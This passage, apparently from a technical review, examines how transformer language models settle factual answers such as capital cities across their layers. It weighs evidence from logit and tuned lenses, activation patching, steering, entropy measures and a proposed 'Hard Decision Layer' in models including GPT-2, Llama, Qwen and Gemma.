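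Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found signs of the same arithmetic inside transformers. They decoded the final position of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, on a prompt asking for the capital of Poland. "Poland" came to the top of the readout first, and in later layers "Warsaw" replaced it. They liken this to a function. The model first forms the argument, "Poland", and then applies something like get_capital to it. According to their analysis, the key part of that change is often a simple addition by a feed-forward block:

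$$h_{\text{Poland}} + m_{\text{capital}} \approx h_{\text{Warsaw}}$$

Bau Lab's *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* describes the updates that Merullo and colleagues found as general get_capital vectors. Adding one to "Poland" makes GPT-2 Medium output "Warsaw", but that change alone could come from a block that stores only this pair. A vector that encoded the step from a country to its capital would also turn "China" into "Beijing", whereas one that simply encoded "Warsaw" would push every country towards "Warsaw".

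Merullo and colleagues studied models from 124 million to 176 billion parameters and found the additive update in tasks such as naming capitals, uppercasing words and forming the past tense. But they say models only sometimes work this way, and they call the addition a key part of the mechanism, which leaves room for other steps. Their prompts included solved examples, so the result doesn't by itself show that models do the same with a prompt that has none, such as "The capital of Poland is".

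Bau Lab also suggests that these updates may be the same vectors one gets by subtracting "Greece" from "Athens" in the part of the state that carries word meaning. This conjecture, if true, would closely link the behaviour of the feed-forward blocks to the older word-vector result.

### The heads that carry the country's name

Merullo and colleagues did not explain how the country gets to the final position. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced this mainly in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. They used 15 countries in 15 phrasings such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". They number layers and heads from 0, so their layer 9 is the tenth.

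Under the logit lens, the country became prominent at the final position in layer 9, and its capital overtook it in layer 10. To find the heads responsible, Lv and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over prompts about all the countries. This removed the information about which country the prompt named. The capital's score fell most when they replaced the output of head 8 in layer 9 or head 0 in layer 10.

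Both heads attend mainly to the country's name. The more attention they give it, the more strongly their output points towards the token for that country, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90. So these heads carry the country's identity to the final position, as the function analogy requires.

Head 8 also does part of the conversion itself. When Lv and colleagues applied its weights to the state at the country's position, correct capitals appeared among the top five tokens. Some capitals appeared even when they used the country's plain token vector. Geva and colleagues found similar heads, with stored associations, in the largest GPT-2. When the prompts asked for a product's developer, head 8 was inactive, but head 0 in layer 10 was still active. Two other heads, in layers 10 and 11, mainly lower the probability of the country's name.

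The feed-forward blocks then work on what the heads have delivered. Lv and colleagues approximated the output of each block as a weighted sum of the head outputs $a_h$ in the same layer, the incoming state $r$ and a constant vector $b$:

$$m \approx b+\sum_h w_h\,a_h+w_r\,r$$

The block strengthens a head's contribution when the head's weight is positive and cancels part of it when the weight is negative. In layer 9, head 8 had the highest weight, 0.08, while most other heads had negative weights, down to −0.64. The block therefore makes the country stand out mostly by reducing other heads' contributions. When the team replaced the real feed-forward outputs with these approximations, the average score of the correct capital hardly changed (13.08 against 13.15), so the approximations capture much of what the blocks do on these prompts.

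The feed-forward block in layer 10 completes the change from country to capital, making the capital the more probable of the two. When Lv and colleagues decoded the block's output alone, both tokens had a probability of zero, so the block changes the balance between them without strongly promoting either. Within the plane spanned by the two tokens' output vectors, the constant $b$ points almost exactly from the country towards the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity for the block's whole output is only 0.361. Both similarities ignore every other dimension of the state, and they measure the direction of the push but not its strength.

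The 31.3% extraction rate that Geva and colleagues reported for GPT-2's feed-forward blocks in their 2023 experiments is probably too low. They counted a block only if the answer was the top token in its decoded output, which would exclude a block like the one in layer 10 even though it moves the capital into first place. Attention can deliver a mixture of country and capital, and a feed-forward block can then raise the capital above the country. On that reading, the two accounts are compatible.

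Word order made little difference to the route. When the prompt was "France's capital is" instead of "the capital of France is", the same two heads remained important and the capital still overtook the country at layer 10. However, the country's probability at layer 9 was about 5%, compared with up to 50% for the original wording. The most probable token at that layer was usually "located".

In larger GPT-2 models, the point of conversion is less sharp. In GPT-2 Medium, the capital first overtook the country at layer 15 of 24. In GPT-2 Large, it moved slightly ahead at layer 22 of 36, but the two stayed close until layer 27, where the country's probability fell sharply. Lv and colleagues place the conversion at layer 27 because the constant part of that layer's feed-forward output points from country to capital more clearly than any other layer's.

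## Interventions that test whether the answer is settled

When a lens shows "Berlin" at some layer, later layers may use that answer, leave it unused or replace it, and the readout at that layer is the same in each case. To find out whether the answer is settled, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes with it, as Lv and colleagues did with single attention heads in GPT-2 small.

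### Readable but unused

A model's last layer can contain an answer that the model does not output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials in which a model chose the wrong candidate in a task with competing variables. In one setting, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's states) recovered the right candidate from the last layer on 73.9% of those trials, compared with about 2% for guessing among roughly 50 candidates. No later layer remained to use this information. The probe had learned a direction that separates the candidates, but the model's output matrix ranked another candidate first.

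A word can also be readable at two positions when the model uses it at only one. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, show this in Gemma-3-4B-it, a Google model with 34 layers, using prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Under the Jacobian lens, the state ("Texas" for Dallas) typically entered the top five words at the city's position by layer 7 and at the final position by layer 23. To test whether the model uses it, they removed the part of the vector $h$ that points along the lens's direction for the old word, $d_{\text{old}}$, and added a larger amount along the direction for a new one:

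$$h' = h-(h\cdot d_{\text{old}})\,d_{\text{old}}+s\,|h\cdot d_{\text{old}}|\,d_{\text{new}}$$

With the strength $s$ set to 4, replacing one state with another at the city's position in layer 21 made the model answer with the new state's capital for 92% of 40 pairs. For example, replacing "Texas" with "California" changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The same edit at the final position produced the new capital for at most 8% of pairs. On the Dallas prompt, the final-position edit made the model answer "California".

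Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy of "Texas" at the city's position. The failed edit at the final position is weaker evidence than the successful one, because it might come too late for the remaining layers to turn a state into a capital. "Texas" came before "Austin" in the final position's readout, as "Poland" came before "Warsaw" in GPT-2 Medium, but that order alone doesn't show that the model computed the second word from the first.

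### Swapping the country or the relation

Agarwal's activation patching replaces the whole state at the final position, so it needs no lens direction. He used eight families of short prompts, whose answers are capitals, official languages, past tenses, present participles, plurals, opposites, comparatives and chemical symbols. He calls the word that fills the template the "entity", such as "France" in "The capital of France is".

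The prompt that receives the new state is the receiver, and the prompt that supplies it is the donor. With "The capital of France is" as the receiver, there are two basic swaps:

- The donor "The capital of Japan is" changes only the entity. The swap succeeds if the model outputs "Tokyo".
- The donor "The official language of France is" changes only the relation. The swap succeeds if the model outputs "French".

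The transfer onset is the first tested layer at which more than 40% of swaps succeed, as long as the next tested layer also passes 40%. The relation curve averages six pairs of relations and the entity curve averages all eight families, so the figures below cover more than capitals.

| Model | Total layers | Relation onset | Entity onset | Relation onset at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
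| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 22 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 18 |

In every model, the swap carries over the relation 10 to 16 layers earlier than the entity, a gap of 31% to 44% of the model's depth. Agarwal calls this 10 to 16 "tested layers", but he tested only every other layer, so the gap covers five to eight tested layers. The true onset could also be one layer earlier than the table shows.

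The relation onset comes before the entity onset in all four models at each of the four thresholds from 20% to 50%, but the size of the gap depends on the threshold. At 50%, the entity onsets stay where they are, but the relation onsets move later and the gap shrinks to between 4 and 10 layers. At 20%, the gap is between 10 and 20 layers.

The thresholds also roughly show how steep the two curves are. Between the 20% and 50% thresholds, the relation onset moves by 8 to 10 layers and the entity onset by at most 2. Across the prompts, the final position therefore comes to control the relation gradually, but it comes to control the choice of entity within a few layers.

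### Separating the relation from the answer

If the relation swap makes the model output "French", the donor state may have carried only the request for a language, or it may have carried the finished answer. Agarwal therefore also used a donor that differs from the receiver in both country and relation, "The official language of Japan is". The model should output "French" if the state carries only the relation, which the model then applies to the country in the receiver prompt, and "Japanese" if the state carries the donor's answer.

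This relation-only transfer peaked at layer 14 in both Llama models, layer 26 in Qwen2.5-3B and layer 20 in Phi-2. At those layers, the relation carried over without the donor's answer in 79% to 86% of cases, and the donor's answer appeared in at most 11%. This is strong evidence that in the middle layers the state at "is" can determine what kind of fact the model gives without determining which country that fact is about.

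In later layers, the donor's own answer became more common than the relation-only answer, with the crossover at layer 18 in both Llama models, layer 32 in Qwen2.5-3B and layer 24 in Phi-2. These crossovers match the entity onsets exactly in three models and fall one tested step earlier in Llama-3-8B. Agarwal presents the control and this competition between relation and entity as experiments that support each other. But both put the same kind of donor into the same kind of receiver, so their agreement on the peak layers adds little evidence.

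Two further controls show that the transfers depend on what the donor state contains, not on the disturbance to the model or the software that performs the swap. Random vectors produced one of the predicted answers in at most 0.8% of cases, and replacing a state with itself left the answer unchanged at least 99.2% of the time.

Agarwal also added a direction to the state instead of replacing it. For relations, the direction was the average difference between states for prompts with the same entity but different relations. Adding it in the middle layers produced the intended result in 62% to 77% of cases, compared with 1% to 25% for directions that represented a change of entity. In the late layers, the entity directions succeeded in 43% to 95% of cases and the relation directions in 41% to 76%. A change of relation at the final position can therefore still take effect after changes of entity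 begin to work.

### Why a swap at the last layer must work

The two ends of each transfer curve follow from the design of a transformer. The next token depends only on the final position's state after the last layer, so replacing that state with the one from the Japan prompt gives the Japan prompt's output, whatever the receiver prompt was. Before the first layer, the two states are the same because both prompts end with "is", so swapping them changes nothing.

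Any entity curve must therefore rise from no transfer to full transfer somewhere, even in a model that settles its answers differently. The useful findings are where the rise begins and how many layers it takes. Agarwal's tests with unrelated donors show that success at a late layer means little. The donors' states imposed an answer in 92% to 97% of cases at the most susceptible late layer, but they produced the relation-only result in no more than 3% of cases at any layer.

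The start of the rise marks roughly the layer at which the final position stops depending on the country's position. After a swap at layer 20 of Llama-3-8B, the final position can still attend to "France" in every remaining layer. If the model nevertheless outputs "Tokyo", what attention collects from "France" after the swap is not enough to restore "Paris". Some information about the country may have reached the final position several layers before the rise starts, but too little to survive a swap.

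A successful swap also doesn't show that the state already contains "Tokyo". In GPT-2 small, the country reached the final position about one layer before its capital overtook it. A swap between those two points could carry over "Japan" and the request for a capital, and the next layers could then compute "Tokyo". The outcome would be settled before the model had computed the answer, so the transfer onset and the commitment layer could differ even with a perfect lens.

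### The reversal at the subject position

Agarwal repeated the entity swap at the subject position, replacing the state from "France" with the state from "Japan". Across 83 pairs from the eight families, this swap succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases in the early and middle layers, while the swap at the final position succeeded in about 2.4%. In the late layers, the subject swap's success rate fell to between 2% and 4%, and the final-position swap's rose to between 88% and 97%. The final-position swap overtook the subject swap at layers 18 to 20 in Llama-3.2-3B, 20 to 22 in Llama-3-8B, 32 in Qwen2.5-3B and 24 to 26 in Phi-2.

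The outcomes at both ends of the network are also guaranteed here. Replacing the vector for "France" with the vector for "Japan" at the very start amounts to rewriting the prompt, and a change at "France" after the last layer can't affect the output. The informative result is again the depth at which the outcome switches, which is close to the entity onset.

Agarwal concludes that the model delays routing and not knowledge. His experiment supports the claim that routing is delayed, but it doesn't show that knowledge isn't. The early success shows that the country's identity is at the subject position, but he would get the same result if the model had not yet looked up anything about the country.

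Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, come closer to testing the second half. They used 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", all of which the model answered correctly. They froze the state at the subject position after layer $\ell$ and supplied that same state to every later layer:

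$$h^{\text{subject}}_{m}\leftarrow h^{\text{subject}}_{\ell}\quad\text{for every } m>\ell$$

They then looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer. On average, it was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, though for a few prompts it was 15 or even 20. So the subject position usually needs no further processing after the first quarter of the model. In the closely related Llama-3-8B, Agarwal's entity onset was layer 20. The two studies used different facts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the delay comes after the model has processed the subject.

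A frozen state can be good enough without already containing "German", because a later attention head could do some of the conversion, as one head in GPT-2 small does with countries and capitals. Freezing also leaves the earlier layers intact, and other positions may already have read from them. When Hochman and colleagues replaced the states in the earlier layers with those for a different person and kept the finished state only for the later layers, Llama failed on 44.5% of its prompts and Qwen on 56%.

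They also found alternative routes to the right answer. A typical search identified a small set of layers at the subject position that was enough to produce it. When they let the search use deeper layers, it found a different sufficient set for 80% of the Llama prompts and 83% of the Qwen prompts. They don't know whether the model uses these deeper routes in ordinary runs. But if a researcher disables some layers and the model still answers correctly, it may have switched to another route, so the result doesn't show that those layers normally do nothing.

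The depth of these spare routes depended on how Hochman and colleagues disabled the other layers. In Llama, the routes ended on average at layer 13.9 when the skipped layers held another person's states, and at layer 17.7 when they held a frozen copy of the right person's state. They suggest that the conflicting information forces the model to compute the answer earlier.

### Are facts irrevocable by layer 12?

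Jacopin (2026) makes a stronger claim about commitment in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* He uses "prolepsis" for a pattern in which a transformer commits to a decision early, attention heads carry it forward, and no later layer corrects it, even if it is wrong. Most of the work concerns rhymes, but he also tested facts in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, and concluded that the factual decision is irrevocable by layer 12.

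For this he used 89 pairs of prompts with different subjects, where the model answers both prompts correctly. He replaced the states at the subject's tokens with states from the other prompt, four layers at a time. This changed 134 of 596 predictions (22.5%) in the first four layers, 17.6% in layers 8 to 11, and none in layers 12 to 15.

The low rate in the first block is odd, because replacing the whole subject at the start should nearly always give the other prompt's answer. Each patch probably replaced only part of the subject. The main difficulty, though, is that he patched the subject position. The drop to zero shows that the output no longer depends on that position after layer 12, the same effect as the collapse in Agarwal's subject swaps, but it doesn't show that the answer can't change.

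Testing that would require changing the activations at the final position after layer 12. Agarwal made such late changes in four other models, including Llama-3.2-3B, and redirected the answer in the great majority of cases. Jacopin reports that adding the difference between the France and Germany states "at any layer" moved the output from "Paris" to "Berlin", with a probability of 39.3%. If that is right, intervening in the late layers can still change the answer.

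Jacopin's direct test of irrevocability covers one rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. He first steered the model towards "around", which reached a probability of 0.457. He then steered it towards "back" in the last three layers, with up to twice the original strength. The probability of "around" rose to 0.509, and that of "back" stayed near 0.00001. This shows that the effect of one early push can withstand one later push. It is weak evidence about facts, since he argues elsewhere in the same work that rhyme planning and factual recall use different parts of the model.

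One could defend the narrower claim that the model's answer rarely reverses without intervention. Jacopin considers the general explanation that each layer adds to the state and so tends to preserve whatever already dominates it. He can't rule out that this, rather than a special circuit, explains irrevocability. Evidence for the narrower claim has to come from following answers through the layers in normal runs.

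### Putting in an answer before the model has one

The opposite mistake is to treat the first layer where an intervention works as the layer where the model decides. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B-it five solved examples followed by a country, so that the prompt ended with "Q: France" and "A:". They then pushed the final position towards another country's capital, such as "Tokyo". The push adds a vector as long as the state itself, along the direction $d_w$ that the output matrix uses to score the word $w$:

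$$h'_\ell=h_\ell+\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,d_w$$

From layer 7 of 34, this push made the chosen capital the top prediction for at least 90% of the items, while random pushes did so for at most 4%.

Yet the model normally settles the answer about 15 layers after the point where the push worked. Replacing the state at the word "Russia" with the state at "Japan" from another prompt still changed the answer to "Tokyo" at layer 21, but from layer 22 onward the answer stayed "Moscow". The output therefore still depended on the state at the country's position up to layer 21.

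It can work that early because later layers add to the state instead of replacing it. If $\Delta$ stands for the change in what the later layers add in response to the push, the last state is

$$h'_L=h_L+\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,d_w+\Delta$$

Unless $\Delta$ cancels the added vector, part of that vector reaches the output matrix and raises the score for "Tokyo". This can happen even if the model hasn't retrieved any capital or received the name of the country.

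The layer at which the push succeeds also depends on the direction chosen. With the Jacobian lens's direction for the same word, the push reached 90% only at layer 28, rather than layer 7, in the same model and on the same capitals. A successful push therefore doesn't by itself show where the model settles on an answer. The two directions have little in common in the middle layers. Their average cosine similarity is 0.06 at layer 8 and reaches 0.79 only at layer 33.

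At layer 20, replacing one country with another at the country's own position, such as "France" with "Japan", produced the new country's capital for 73% of pairs when the edit used the Jacobian lens's direction, compared with 2% for the output matrix's direction. Copying the whole state from the other prompt succeeded for up to 99% of pairs. These edits change the country information that later layers use, so the model still has to find the capital. This makes them a better test of how the model itself reaches the answer than adding the answer at the end.

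An intervention's effect also depends on its strength. In Jacopin's experiments on facts, changes smaller than about 1.2 times the distance between the two prompts' states mostly disappeared within one or two layers. A small change can therefore fail at a layer where a large one succeeds. Swaps have the advantage of using a state the model really produced to set the size of the change, but combining that state with the rest of the receiver prompt is still artificial.

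### Gradual states and abrupt effects

Transfer can rise sharply across layers even when the state changes more gradually. Suppose that after a swap at one layer, "Tokyo" scores 3 points below "Paris", and that moving the swap up a layer raises its relative score by 2 points each time. The difference goes from −3 to −1 to 1 to 3, so the top answer changes from "Paris" to "Tokyo" in a single step. If these were the only two possible answers, the probability of "Tokyo" would go from 5% to 27%, 73% and 95%. If the difference crosses zero at about the same layer for many prompts, the share of successful swaps rises sharply there, even though the difference for each prompt changes at a constant rate.

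Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, intervened on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 0.3 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B using 144 prompts of the form "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from May is". They averaged the states for each month and added the difference between two averages to a state, either at the starting month's position to change that month or at the final position to change the predicted month.

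Changes to the starting month had more effect than changes at the final position in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and less in the last third. The effect was measured by how far the scores of the old and new months moved apart, so the pattern doesn't depend on counting only complete changes of answer. This agrees with Agarwal's reversal, in a task that requires some arithmetic as well as recall.

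To study the states without intervening, Haim and McNamee used 1,000 Wikipedia passages that all ended in a full stop. For each pair of passages, they compared the distance between the states at the full stop with the difference between the model's predictions. The correlation between the two rose gradually through the layers. The states of passages with similar predictions moved closer together over much of the model's depth rather than at a single layer.

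When the compared tokens were different words, the change was less gradual. The angles between their states did not correlate with the predictions in the early layers and became clearly related to them only in the late phase. The gradual result fits the Germany and France prompts better, since both end in the same word, "is". However, the sharp effects come from month prompts and the gradual ones from Wikipedia text, so the study doesn't show both patterns in the same answers.

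In further interventions, replacing only the direction of the final position's state, while keeping the vector's length, still redirected the month in the late layers. Changing only the length had no useful effect at any layer. This is expected at the last layer, because the final normalisation rescales the vector before the output matrix is applied.

*We Can Predict Which Layer Will Matter Most* (2026) argues that gradual states and abrupt commitment are compatible. It is an unreviewed preprint on Zenodo, an open research repository, with no authors listed. It reports that swaps in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost no effect until 62% to 71% of the model's depth, then changed the output abruptly. GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, so this range is about one layer wide in that model. Agarwal's entity onsets fall within the range in the two Llama models (63% and 64%) but later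 in Phi-2 (75%) and Qwen2.5-3B (89%).

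## How probability concentrates on one answer, and what later layers change

In Llama-2-7B, the probability of "Berlin" rose from under 1% to 96% in five layers. A probability can rise this sharply while the scores behind it grow at a constant rate, so the jump doesn't establish that the answer emerged suddenly. An average over many facts can also rise smoothly even if each answer emerges abruptly. The shape of a probability curve is therefore weak evidence about how the model arrives at its answer, unless one knows how the curve was made.

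### Entropy

Researchers often measure how concentrated a distribution is by its entropy. If token $v$ has probability $p(v)$, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

When all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary are equally likely, the entropy is at its maximum of $\log_2 50{,}000$, or about 15.6 bits. When "Berlin" has a probability of 96% and the other tokens share the remaining 4% equally, the entropy is about 0.9 bits. If one other token, such as "located", has the whole 4%, the entropy is 0.24 bits.

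Entropy doesn't depend on which token has which probability, so swapping the probabilities of "Berlin" and "Munich" leaves it unchanged. Low entropy means the readout concentrates probability on a few tokens, but the top token may be the wrong city or a filler word such as "the". The early "nt" readout in Llama-2-7B, for instance, was unrelated to Germany, however high its probability was.

### Steady growth can look sudden

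Suppose that 50,000 rival tokens all have a logit (the score before softmax) of 0, and that the answer has a logit of $z$. Its probability is then

$$p=\frac{e^z}{e^z+50{,}000}$$

| Logit of the answer | Probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.6% | 15.0 bits |
| 10 | 30.6% | 11.7 bits |
| 12 | 76.5% | 4.5 bits |
| 14 | 96.0% | 0.9 bits |

If every layer adds 2 to the answer's logit, its probability can rise from 5.6% to 96.0% in three layers, even though those layers add no more than the others. The probability passes one half when $e^z$, where $z$ is the answer's logit, exceeds the combined weight of the rivals. Here that happens at a logit of 10.8, and with only 1,000 rivals it would happen at 6.9.

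In this example, the answer ranks first as soon as its logit exceeds 0. At a logit of 2, its probability is only 0.015%, and if the logit rises by 2 per layer, the probability takes over four more layers to reach one half. In a real model, rival tokens have unequal logits, so an answer usually needs a higher logit to rank first. Still, the commitment layer, which depends on rank, can come well before the layers where the probability visibly rises.

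The Berlin trace is compatible with steady growth in log-odds. The probability rises from 1% to 96%, a gain of 7.8 in log-odds, or about 1.6 per layer over layers 20 to 24. One large jump would fit the same endpoints, but *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* describes the rise as gradual. The steepness of the probability curve is not evidence that a single layer determines the answer.

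### Averages can hide sudden jumps

Averaging can have the opposite effect, making sudden jumps look gradual. If 100 facts each jump from a probability of 0 to 1 in a single layer, with ten jumping at each layer from 11 to 20, the average rises by 0.1 per layer. At layer 15 the average is 0.5, the same as if every fact had a probability of 0.5.

The standard deviation across facts distinguishes the two cases. At layer 15, it is 0.5 when half the facts have jumped and 0 when all of them are halfway. Researchers can also align the curves at each fact's steepest layer before averaging them. However, the steepest step in a noisy curve is partly due to chance, so aligning the curves this way makes the average look more abrupt than it should.

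### Adding and removing candidates

Probability doesn't simply become more concentrated from the first layer to the last. Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Lens*, decoded each layer with the logit lens and computed the change in entropy from the layer before:

$$\Delta H_\ell=H_\ell-H_{\ell-1}$$

They interpret an increase in entropy as expansion, meaning that the model considers more candidates for the next token, and a decrease as pruning. To check this, they defined the candidates as the smallest set of top-ranked tokens that together hold 60% of the probability. In four Llama and Gemma models, the rank correlation between changes in entropy and changes in the number of candidates was between 0.74 and 0.88. Neighbouring layers also shared many of their candidates, so the changes mostly enlarge or shrink an existing set.

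The pattern of entropy across layers differs between model families. Ali and colleagues compared 12 models with up to 9 billion parameters, using a blank prompt and averaging over the generated tokens. In the GPT models, entropy started high and gradually fell. In the Llama models, it started low, then stayed high for many layers and fell only towards the end. A researcher who took the first low-entropy layer as the point where a Llama model settles on its answer would therefore pick a layer near the start.

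These averages may not hold for a capital-city prompt, because the entropy curves depend on what the prompt asks for. In a separate experiment, the team asked models to continue short stories, count their words, or identify their main ideas. A simple classifier could tell these three tasks apart from the curves with very high accuracy.

Ali and colleagues also tested whether expansion matters for the answer. They had the models answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while skipping the layers that increased entropy most, the layers that decreased it most, or random layers. In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest increase reduced accuracy to chance. In three of the four Gemma models, skipping expansion layers lowered accuracy more than skipping pruning layers, but in Gemma-2-2B-it, skipping pruning layers lowered it more.

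The Llama result doesn't establish that the model fails because it has too few candidates. A Llama model's entropy starts low and has to rise to the plateau, so the largest increase may well come early. Removing an early layer changes the input to every later layer, and comparing against randomly chosen layers doesn't control for that.

### Seeding, separating and writing out the candidates

High entropy under the logit lens can also mean that the output matrix can't yet decode the state. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, provide evidence of how large this effect can be. They trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on 226 million tokens of general text.

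For each layer, they found the directions in the state to which the lens applies its strongest corrections, and measured how similar these directions were to those at the next layer. In every model, the similarity rose, stayed roughly level and then fell. They used the two bends in this curve to divide the depth into three phases:

- **Seeding** covers about the first 20% of the depth. The layers add candidates, and the token that the model finally ranks first already leads at 20% of positions, rising to 35%.
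- **Separating** covers about 59%. One candidate pulls ahead of the others, and the eventual token comes to lead at about 56% of positions.
- **Writing out** covers the last 21%. The layers make much larger changes to the state, up to ten times as large, and turn the leading candidate into a form that the output matrix can decode.

Those percentages of positions come from the tuned lens. Under the logit lens, the eventual token ranked first at about 1% of positions in the first phase, 3% to 10% in the second and 30% to 50% in the third. The logit lens would suggest that nearly all the concentration happens in the last fifth of the model, while the tuned lens shows it building up gradually. The long high-entropy stretch that Ali and colleagues found in Llama models may partly come from the logit lens too, though Lombardo and colleagues tested no Llama models.

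The tuned lens can succeed at early layers even if the model does not yet have a candidate answer in the usual sense. In ordinary text, the current word is often enough to guess the next one, as when "the" follows "of". A trained lens can learn such pairs, and it can also predict what later layers will compute. A lead at 20% of positions near the first layer is therefore weak evidence about facts such as Berlin being the capital of Germany.

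Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for what each phase does is correlational, since they didn't intervene on the states. The change in how the prediction is encoded is well supported, because it appears in all eight models. The claim that the model chooses between candidates in the middle phase is an interpretation, though it is consistent with one further measurement. Near the start, the eventual token was in the tuned lens's top five about twice as often as in first place, but by the last phase it was there only 1.2 to 1.5 times as often.

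### The Hard Decision Layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal report a much more abrupt change at the Hard Decision Layer, their name for the layer where the average rank of the model's eventual choice improves most under the logit lens. Each prompt contained a question with four lettered options and an instruction to output only the letter, and ended with an open bracket so that the next token should be "A", "B", "C" or "D".

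The models tested were Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Granite-3.3-2B, all trained to follow instructions. In Qwen3-4B on CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 0.26, about what guessing would give, to 0.87 at layer 25 of 36. The final accuracy was 0.86.

As on QASC, the questions settled at about the same depth. Just before layer 25, the eventual choice had an average rank of 2.42 with a standard deviation of 1.07, close to the 2.5 and 1.12 expected from ranking four letters at random. At layer 25, the average was 1.01 and the standard deviation 0.10, so the eventual choice ranked first for 99 of the 100 questions and second for the other. The accuracy figures are less clear, because one caption describes them as averages over all the layers before and after the jump, and another as values at single layers.

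The printed formula for the layer is

$$\ell_{\text{HDL}}=\arg\max_\ell\big[\overline{\text{rank}}_\ell(1)-\overline{\text{rank}}_{\ell-1}(1)\big]$$

Here $\overline{\text{rank}}_\ell(1)$ is the average rank at layer $\ell$ of the option the model finally chooses. An improving option moves towards rank 1, so the difference is negative (−1.41 at layer 25 in the example above). Taking the maximum would pick the layer where the option's average rank worsens most. The text describes the largest decrease, and the reported layers match that description, so the mistake is probably only in the formula.

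### Choosing a letter

The Hard Decision Layer is the layer where the model chooses an option letter, which may come after the layer where it chooses an answer. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Germany and option B is "Berlin". The model could identify Berlin at an early layer and convert it to "B" only at layer 25. Until then, accuracy measured on the four letters would stay near 25% whether or not the model had identified the city.

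The effect of the labels supports this reading. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal gave Qwen3-4B the same QASC questions with different answer labels. With letters, accuracy was 0.70 at layer 25 and 0.72 at the end; with Roman numerals, it was 0.57 and 0.77. Both versions required the same knowledge, so the work remaining after layer 25 must have depended on the labels. The two researchers think the layer has a role specific to multiple-choice questions, since its position hardly varies with the subject matter.

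On SuperGPQA, the layer was 23 for Llama instead of 18, and 33 for Granite instead of 32, which contradicts the claim that each model has one fixed layer. Llama's average rank improved only from 2.11 to 1.58 at layer 23. When no layer's improvement is much larger than the rest, which one is largest can easily depend on the sample of 100 questions. After fine-tuning (further training on similar questions), Llama's layer on SuperGPQA was 18, as on the other datasets.

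The position was the same with three, four or five options, and fine-tuning did not change it in the other seven combinations of model and dataset. In a brief test on maths problems, where Qwen3-4B wrote its solution freely, the top token also tended to stabilise around layer 25, but with a less pronounced jump. This is suggestive, but it is not enough to show that the model recalls the name of a capital at that depth.

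### The decline after the peak

*Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* attributes the fall in the probability of "Berlin" after layer 24 to the model finding more alternative continuations. Entropy can therefore rise again after the answer has become the most probable continuation.

The same post gives another example of later layers favouring more general words. The attention output of layer 24 tended to decode to countries and related words, even when the prompt wasn't about them. For "My favorite dish to eat is", the output decoded to cuisines such as Asian and Italian, but later layers replaced these with more generic continuations.

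Lv and colleagues found a steeper decline in GPT-2 small, where the probabilities of both the country and the capital fell sharply in the last two of the 12 layers on their capital-city prompts. For similar prompts, Merullo and colleagues had described the last layers as a phase in which the answer stays in first place, but they tracked rank, and a token can keep first place while losing most of its probability.

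Lv and colleagues trace the decline in the last layer to two causes. Most of the attention heads there attend to the first token of the prompt, and some of them output common tokens such as "and", "a" and the full stop, which dilute the signal for the capital. The feed-forward block then pushes the state towards an "average" token, calculated as the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by how often each token occurs in the training text. In GPT-2 small, the constant part of the block's output has a cosine similarity of 0.933 with this average vector.

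They removed both causes and found that these components substantially lower the capital's probability. Restricting the heads in the last layer to the final position raised the capital's probability after that layer's attention from 13.41% to 31.68%. When they also subtracted the constant part of the feed-forward output, the capital's final probability was 25.93%, compared with 5.53% in the unaltered model.

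They call this an anti-overconfidence mechanism. Training penalises a model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that comes next, so confident mistakes bring a large penalty. Suppose "Berlin" follows the prompt half the time, and treat every other continuation as a single alternative. A model that gives "Berlin" 96% then has an average penalty of 2.35 bits, while one that gives it 50% has a penalty of 1 bit.

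By the same reasoning, the lower probability may be the better prediction. GPT-2 small often predicted "not" as the next word, and "The capital of France is not" is a good start to a sentence. The experiment shows how the last layer reduces the capital's probability, but it doesn't show that 25.93% would predict real text better than 5.53%. Lv and colleagues saw the decline across several models and tasks, but they could test the link to average word frequency only in the GPT-2 family. They call that part of the explanation anecdotal.

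Some of the peak may also come from the logit lens, which leaves out the later layers' constant push towards common words. A tuned lens corrects for this, so it should show a lower peak and a smaller decline on the same prompts.

### Lower-ranked tokens settle later

After the top token settles, the lower-ranked tokens keep changing rank. Lioubashevski and colleagues found that tokens tend to settle in order of rank in GPT2-XL, using 60,000 tokens of news text. The same tendency appeared in an image classifier and, for the top three tokens, in a speech recognition model.

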